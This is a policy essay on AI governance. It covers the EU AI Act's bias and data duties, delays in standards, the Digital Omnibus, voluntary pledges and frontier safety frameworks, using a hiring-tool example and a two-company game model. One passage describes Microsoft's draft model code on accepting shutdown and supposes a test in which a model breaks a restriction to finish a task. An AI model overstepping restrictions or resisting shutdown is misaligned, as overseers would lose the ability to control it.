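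Coverage is less certain where no regulator has clear responsibility. A rejected job applicant might have one complaint about personal data, which the Information Commissioner handles, and another about disability discrimination, which the equality regulator and the employment tribunals handle. Each body applies its own law, and none has a duty to apply all five principles to the case.

### Japan's statute and Australia's change of course

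Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. As Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, the Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no penalties for those that refuse, so for them the statute works much like soft law. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy, still carry penalties.

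Publicity can put more pressure on a large company with a reputation to protect than on a small vendor that few people have heard of. Prabhakar and colleagues assess only the text of national policies, so their comparison can't show whether Japanese companies have changed their behaviour.

Australia considered binding rules and then decided against them. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. On the same day it published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, nine of them nearly identical to the proposed ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail was for companies to consult the people affected, while the tenth mandatory one would have required an assessment to demonstrate compliance.

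In October 2025 the Australian government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance built around six practices. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it set aside the proposed mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, with a new AI safety institute to advise regulators. A retailer can therefore still follow most of what the government once proposed to require, but does not have to show anyone that it has.

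### Conditions that recur

The clearest difference between the more and less successful cases is whether the regulator could see what was happening. Australian inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each nursing home, and British data protection officials examined recruitment tools from the inside. By contrast, the FSA barely watched Northern Rock, and New York City waited for complaints while its own hotline sent them elsewhere. In all four cases, the wording of the principles or rules mattered less than what the regulator could see. Day and Klein similarly warn in *The Regulation of Nursing Homes* that formal rules do not necessarily show how a system works in practice.

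Principles also seem to depend on people already roughly agreeing about what they mean. Breedon, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, argues that principles work for English solicitors because most solicitors recognise questionable conduct when they see it, and doubts that the AI industry has such a shared understanding. The industry might develop one, since Australian nursing homes acquired much of theirs within a few years through negotiation and training. Trust may also help. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance improved more where inspectors trusted a home's managers, but inspectors may have trusted the managers whose compliance was already improving.

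The evidence that tougher penalties improve compliance is mixed. In *Stanko* the criminal penalty was part of the problem, while the LIBOR fines punished conduct that no specific rule covered. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found partial support for the idea that nursing-home managers comply more when they think detection is more certain, but no support for an effect from the certainty or severity of punishment. Nursing-home regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the result may not carry over to fines of tens of millions. Still, it fits New York, where raising a fine of $1,500 a day would change little while hardly anyone was looking for breaches.

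Punishment may also do little against companies that comply only on paper. *Regulating Aged Care*, a later comparison of nursing-home regulation in Australia, Britain and the United States, found that gaming and ritualism were greater problems than open defiance. A bias audit based on random numbers is a similar form of paper compliance. This is harder to police in hiring tools than in nursing homes, because a resident can tell an inspector that the food is bad, while a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the tool treated anyone else.

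## From principle to statute to technical standard in the EU

The EU turned much of its list of AI principles into binding law, whereas Britain asked its existing regulators to apply its own list. The AI Act's preamble repeats the seven requirements from the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* but describes them as non-binding. The binding versions are mostly in Articles 10 to 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. Standards bodies are still writing the technical details.

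### What became of the seven requirements

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. Comparing it with the guidelines gives this picture for high-risk systems:

| Requirement in 2019 | Binding duties in the Act | What the Act narrows, omits or leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Only some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
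| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No minimum accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and management of data sets | Mostly leaves privacy to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers | Applicants can ask for an explanation but do not see the documentation |
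| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: look for biases in the data and address them | Diverse teams and consultation of affected people are voluntary (Article 95) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none | Environmental sustainability is voluntary (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Article 17: quality management; Article 43: conformity assessment; fines | No right to compensation for people harmed |

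Under Article 95, the Commission's AI Office and national governments encourage companies to sign voluntary codes of conduct, which companies can ignore without being fined. These codes can cover the guidelines, energy-efficient programming, inclusive design and the effect of AI on vulnerable people.

The Act retains less of societal and environmental well-being than of any other principle in the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers were supposed to consider AI's effects on work and skills, but the Act does not require this.

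Fairness also became narrower. In the guidelines, it included a just distribution of benefits and costs and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress, while Article 10 covers only the data. A ranking tool can also treat people unfairly because of the cut-off score a retailer chooses or the way recruiters use the results. Other articles or discrimination law would have to address those problems.

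Some vague principles became more precise in the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Companies must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but the logs may be gone if an applicant complains after a year.

### What Article 10 requires of the ranking tool

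The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the data duties as amended. They apply to the data that engineers use to train, tune and test a model. The vendor must manage how it collects and prepares these data and state its assumptions about what they measure. Stating assumptions matters in hiring because past hiring decisions show whom recruiters chose, not who would have done the job well.

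The vendor must then examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 10 singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If the ranking tool puts few women on the shortlist, the retailer will hire few women, and a new version trained on those hires may rank women even lower.

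Data sets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Suppose 5% of applicants are suitable people with a career gap due to disability, as in the risk register above. A test set of 2,000 CVs that mirrors the applicants exactly contains 100 of these people. If the tool wrongly marks down 20 of them, the true error rate could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many CVs, or 8,000.

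A representative test set can be too small to reveal discrimination against a minority. The vendor could add CVs from 300 more disabled people, since Article 10 lets providers meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets. But the article does not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable.

If the vendor built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, it probably never saw most of the training data. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, but a small vendor may not be able to get all of this from a very large model developer.

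### Bias tests that need sensitive data

EU privacy law restricts testing for bias against disabled applicants because it treats health, like ethnicity, as a "special category" of personal data. Companies generally may not process such data without a specific legal ground. Gender is not a special category, so the vendor can test for gender bias under the ordinary privacy rules.

The Act originally made its exception for bias testing in Article 10, and only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers such as the retailer, and to other AI systems and models. A company may use special categories of data only where strictly necessary, and it must:

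- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- limit re-use of the data and protect them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms
- restrict access to authorised people and document that access
- keep the data from any other party
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why it needed them

These are sensible protections, but they make repeated testing awkward. A vendor that deletes its disability data after fixing one version may have to collect it again for the next. On a literal reading, the retailer also can't send information about its applicants' disabilities to the vendor. The retailer and the vendor, which can retrain the model, could then each run tests but not pool their data.

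Article 4a does not require deployers to test for bias, so they can ignore the new option. The retailer might prefer not to know, because evidence of bias could help an applicant sue.

### How a harmonised standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has limited product laws to essential requirements and left technical details to European standards. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI standards.

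A technical standard starts with a request from the Commission. The first such request for AI was sent on 22 May 2023. Experts appointed by national standards bodies then write a draft. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on the text. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

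Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity, so a vendor that follows the standard doesn't have to prove compliance separately, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The vendor may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, but this usually costs more and the result is less certain.

According to the European Commission's revised request of 2025, the presumption of conformity extends only to requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider follows. It also concerns only the AI Act, so a disabled applicant can still sue for discrimination even if the tool meets every standard.

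### The missed deadlines and the first standard

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

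The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for the Act's quality management duty. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and their understanding of "risk". A vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore cannot rely on its certificate for the presumption of conformity.

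The first European standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a provider's quality management system in any sector. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

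EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management. It can help the vendor show that somebody is responsible for bias tests, but it doesn't determine which results are good enough. Two other drafts, prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets, are more relevant to that question. Both were still unfinished in October 2026, as were the standards on risk management and conformity assessment.

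CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, so the Commission cited it roughly four months after approval. At that pace, they would have to approve the bias standard by about August 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the duties for hiring tools begin in December. Vendors would then have almost no time to apply it.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. In early 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it said it might fill the gaps with guidance, which is quicker to issue but doesn't create that presumption.

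### Who decides what counts as fair

A bias standard could require vendors to compare selection rates, error rates or both, and could set a maximum gap. Each option affects who gets an interview, so experts in a private organisation would be making a choice about values. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that standards bodies would do the real rule-making under the Act.

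Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt developed the objection in a separate paper on the Act, *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*. Standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer the hard questions themselves, but a standard that only records what everyone already agrees on will leave those questions to companies while giving the public a false sense of safety. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that require minimum tests and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy can decide those questions in each local setting.

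The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the problem harder. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A cybersecurity standard may be able to do all three. But if a fairness standard doesn't set the acceptable gap between groups, the vendor has to choose it, and if the standard sets the gap at, say, 20%, it effectively interprets what the law means by bias.

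Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the committee's membership, arguing that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public can't see whom the experts represent. Working documents are confidential. Participants who use information from meetings promise not to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation unless the official minutes include it or that person has agreed.

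In its reply, the Commission argued that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It pointed out that its officials attend the meetings without a vote, that anyone can comment on drafts, and that member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard. Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses also take part, with EU funding. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only its work on AI.

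The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is only weak evidence against the charge that industry dominates, because the Commission has no official data on affiliations, and an "independent" expert might be a consultant with industry clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

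On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but also suggests ways to make the standards bodies more open. That conclusion is a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises those bodies. It doesn't settle whether they should be making such choices, because the Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct, not the design of the Act.

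The Commission's review may also be weakest on questions of value. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. A maximum gap of either 20% or 10% could fit the wording of Article 10, so the Commission might have no grounds to prefer one over the other.

Laux and colleagues propose public reporting, which would expose the choice. But publication alone doesn't stop employers from using tools with very low ratios, as New York City's law shows. It might be better for the standard to define the tests and for legislators, or an authority answerable to them, to set the acceptable gap.

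### How the vendor assesses itself

Without a bias standard, the vendor has to make its own case that the tool complies. The technical documentation must describe the data, the tests and the measures of potentially discriminatory impact, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Where appropriate, the instructions for the retailer must describe how well the tool performs for particular groups of people.

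For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider may need a notified body, an independent, government-approved organisation that checks products. For the other high-risk uses the Act lists, including employment, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own work. The preamble justifies this partly by product certifiers' limited experience with such systems.

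The provider has three things to verify, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

1. Its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI.
3. The way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

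The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. If the vendor later modifies the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

Suppose the vendor finds that its tool recommends women at 0.7 times the rate of men. It could decide that the gap reflects differences in experience, write down its reasoning and sign the declaration. No outsider has to read that reasoning before the retailer starts using the tool, so the mark on the product doesn't show whether the vendor was careful.

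### What an authority can check and fine

Outside scrutiny comes after the sale, from the national market surveillance authority. It can demand the documentation and data sets, and can obtain the source code if it needs it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request information through the authority. If one company had developed both the ranking tool and the general-purpose model underneath, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool instead.

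These powers are much stronger than those New York City has used so far, because an authority with the data sets can rerun the vendor's tests. It could check whether 100 disabled applicants were enough, or whether the 0.7 ratio persists among equally experienced men and women. If the tool fails, the authority can order it corrected, withdrawn or recalled.

Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A small vendor with a turnover of €30 million faces a maximum fine of €900,000, and a larger vendor with a turnover of €600 million faces a maximum of €18 million. The retailer, with a turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its own duties as a deployer.

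Self-assessment is therefore only as reliable as the checks that follow it. A vendor that expects an authority to rerun its tests has a strong reason to write honest documentation. But many national authorities were not ready to make such checks by the summer of 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The late standards and missing authorities were the main reasons for Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament reported approving it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for uses such as hiring would have begun.

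Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with these dates as the latest possible start. The legislators chose fixed dates, so companies know when the duties start, but the duties will start even if the bias standard is late again.

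In the regulation's preamble, the legislators argue that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and could have significantly raised its cost. This is a reasonable but not conclusive argument for postponement, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the vendor could have tested its data for bias without one. The lack of authorities is a stronger reason, since unenforced duties mostly burden the companies that take them seriously.

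Some critics wanted the EU to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and applying the requirements later only postpones the problem. The amending regulation reduces some paperwork for smaller firms but leaves most of Articles 10 to 15 unchanged, so the description is largely fair for a company selling a hiring tool. Whether those articles demand too much is harder to judge because no one has had to comply with them yet.

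Digital rights groups criticised the wider package of EU amendments from the opposite side, as a retreat from existing protections. Their concern has some merit in hiring. Discrimination and privacy law still protect applicants during the delay, but vendors do not have to produce the documentation that would help an applicant show what went wrong.

A less noticed provision could extend the delay for some tools. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A vendor could therefore release its ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers for years. It would also have a reason not to significantly redesign a biased model, since that would end the exemption.

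## Industry self-regulation and how well companies keep their commitments

Until the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin, how much the vendor tests its ranking tool for bias depends on older laws, its customers and its own promises. Frontier developers have made some of the industry's most detailed promises, and outsiders have checked a few of them.

### From company principles to safety frameworks

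Company principles are usually the least specific kind of commitment. Google's AI Principles of June 2018, for example, included avoiding unfair bias but did not specify how to measure it. Principles can also include something close to a rule. The same document listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, so anyone who learned of a Google contract to build a weapon could have called it a breach without weighing any values.

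Some developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

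An outsider with access to a model could test this by setting tasks that the model can finish only by breaking a restriction. If the model broke the restriction, that would not prove that Microsoft had broken its commitment, because developers cannot yet train models to follow such documents reliably. Microsoft had not used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

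In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises, often to a government. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find weaknesses, reporting publicly on capabilities and risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

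The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it did not apply to new models from a company that stayed just behind the leader. The September version instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they set themselves.

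Six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

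### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

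Most frameworks consist of "if-then" commitments, which work in four steps:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, such as a model knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon.
2. It tests each new model to find out whether the model has reached the threshold.
3. If so, it must add stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse and theft of the weights.
4. It decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it.

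The second step has turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because knowing biology is different from helping an amateur succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

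In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards even though it was uncertain whether its model had reached the threshold that required them. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. A less cautious company could have interpreted the same test results as showing that its model was still below the threshold.

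### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Companies know their own models best and can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic's framework, for example, appeared two years before California passed SB 53. A company can also apply one framework in every country where it sells a model, while a state's authority ends at its borders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk.

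Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good practices can also spread through competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a company attracts staff and customers by behaving responsibly, and its rivals copy it to keep up. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has a stake in this strategy, but his account fits the publicly known fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

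Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The main objection to self-regulation is that a company has a conflict of interest when it decides how much safety it can afford. Delaying a release costs it money, while much of the harm from a bad model falls on other people. The research that Wilfley and colleagues review also describes "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethical language to improve its reputation without letting it constrain product decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed.

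The evidence is mixed on whether companies publish safety frameworks to fend off legislation, a charge Seger takes seriously. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish these frameworks, so there the voluntary practice prepared the way for law. Anthropic supported SB 53 but also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

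### Two companies and one safeguard

A small example shows why a company might break a promise that it sincerely wants to keep. Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool and its only competitor have both promised to pay for an independent bias test before every release. The test is expensive and delays each new version by two months. The table gives each company's annual profit in millions of euros, with the vendor's first:

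| | Competitor keeps the test | Competitor drops the test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the test | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Vendor drops the test | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the competitor keeps the test, the vendor earns €4 million by dropping it and €3 million by keeping it. If the competitor drops the test, the vendor earns €2 million by dropping it and €1 million by keeping it. Dropping the test pays €1 million more in both cases, and the competitor faces the same choice. Both therefore drop it and earn €2 million each, although each would have earned €3 million if both had kept their promises. The table doesn't include the losses of applicants whom an untested tool wrongly rejects.

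A penalty can deter the vendor from dropping the test if the expected penalty is more than the €1 million the vendor would gain. The expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a broken promise would cost the vendor €5 million in fines and lost customers, but outsiders would discover it only 10% of the time, the expected penalty is €0.5 million and the vendor still gains by dropping the test. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the expected penalty is €1.5 million and the vendor should keep the test. Better monitoring can therefore deter the vendor as well as a larger fine can.

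The penalty has to apply to both companies. If customers would punish the vendor but have never heard of the competitor, the vendor keeps the test and earns 1 while the competitor drops it and earns 4. A company with a reputation for safety fears this position most.

A race to the top would mean that the numbers in the table are wrong. If keeping the test brought in recruits and customers worth more than €1 million a year, both companies would keep it even without a penalty. The benefit is probably large enough for some safeguards but not others. A retailer may pay more for a tool with a good bias test because the test lowers its own legal risk, but it gains little from a vendor's precautions against a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

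Repetition can help too. Suppose each company keeps the test until the other drops it, and then drops it permanently. A company that breaks its promise gains €1 million in the first year and loses €1 million in every later year, because it earns 2 instead of 3. If d is the value today of a euro earned next year, keeping the promise pays as long as

d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 0.5

Most businesses value a euro earned next year at far more than 50 cents today, so two vendors who expect to compete for decades should be able to keep their promises. But each must be able to see whether the other has dropped the test. The arrangement also fails if a company believes that whoever leads this year will win for good, because later years matter little to it. Some people in frontier AI believe something like this, which makes promises harder to sustain there than in hiring software.

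### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Two older American industries regulated themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice that it required its members to adopt.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size and the type of chemicals it made. Members did not reduce their relative emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they did so more slowly. Companies with poor records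 were also more likely to be members.

King and Lenox attribute this to the programme's lack of explicit sanctions, which let a company enjoy the reputation of membership without doing the work. The study is limited because companies chose whether to join and because emissions data do not capture other parts of the programme, such as transport and emergency planning. But if membership had greatly improved how companies handled pollution, the emissions data should have shown it.

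Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set safety standards and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) concludes that the institute substantially improved safety. The institute's teams graded each plant, and its leaders announced the grades at meetings of the companies' chief executives, so executives whose plants had scored poorly were embarrassed in front of their peers.

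Peer pressure alone was not always enough. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives left. Rees treats the regulator's power to close plants as an important reason companies listened to the institute.

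The two-company example helps to explain the difference. The institute's inspectors could see which nuclear companies were breaking the rules, and the regulator could impose a penalty far larger than the gain. These companies also had less to gain from breaking the rules, because most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. Each knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. Chemical companies, by contrast, competed with one another, and Responsible Care at first had no comparable inspections. However, Rees's evidence comes from only one industry. Federal safety rules also became stricter after 1979, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the institute.

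A catastrophe caused by one frontier AI developer would probably damage the others, as in nuclear power, but AI developers compete at least as fiercely as chemical companies. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes technical reports on safety frameworks but, unlike the nuclear institute, does not inspect its members' work.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

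Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of how well companies kept the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

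The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers. Five of the other ten companies scored exactly 37%, which may reflect how little smaller companies publish more than how they behave.

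Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible because eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.) The average was 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep security measures secret, but not these rewards, which work only if people know about them.

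A high score can also be weak evidence that a company keeps its commitments. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%, partly because those that made no such models received full marks. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. One commitment mentions avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, but none of the 30 indicators is specifically about bias, so a company could score 100% and still sell a model that ranks disabled applicants too low.

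A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores also can't show what the pledges changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

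Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, fit each company's role, and require companies to report on their progress.

### What the frameworks contain

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House pledges, but reviewers have found large gaps in them too. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified when they would stop developing a model.

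The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, having come from industries with decades of accident data. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company with a thin document could still have careful engineers. But if a company's framework never specifies when development should stop, the company cannot break it by continuing.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google wrote its 2018 principles after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. It promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue.

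Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Google's James Manyika explained the change in a blog post. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

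Human Rights Watch replied that Google's sudden change showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The revision replaced a prohibition that outsiders could check with a principle that Google interprets itself, though Google's reasons may be sincere, and many people think democracies need good military technology. Keeping the pledge had also come to mean turning down work that rivals would accept, since OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

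### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pausing the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft of its model weights by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

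Anthropic mainly argued, as in the two-company example, that if it paused while others continued, it could fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to convince them, and American politics had turned against regulation.

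According to Williams and Freund, another of Anthropic's reasons is that a commitment to pause gives a company an incentive not to admit that its model has reached a threshold. This is a serious weakness in any if-then commitment when the company does its own testing.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. In the first version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover a competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that its promise was unconditional.

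Critics differ over how much the change matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he also thinks that openly abandoning a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, similarly prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

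This defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about incentives. Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if its competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In the two-company example, both policies amount to "I will do what you do", but the outcome can depend on where the companies start. Two companies that start by keeping the safeguard can stay at 3 each, while two that start without it can stay at 2 each, both waiting for the other to move.

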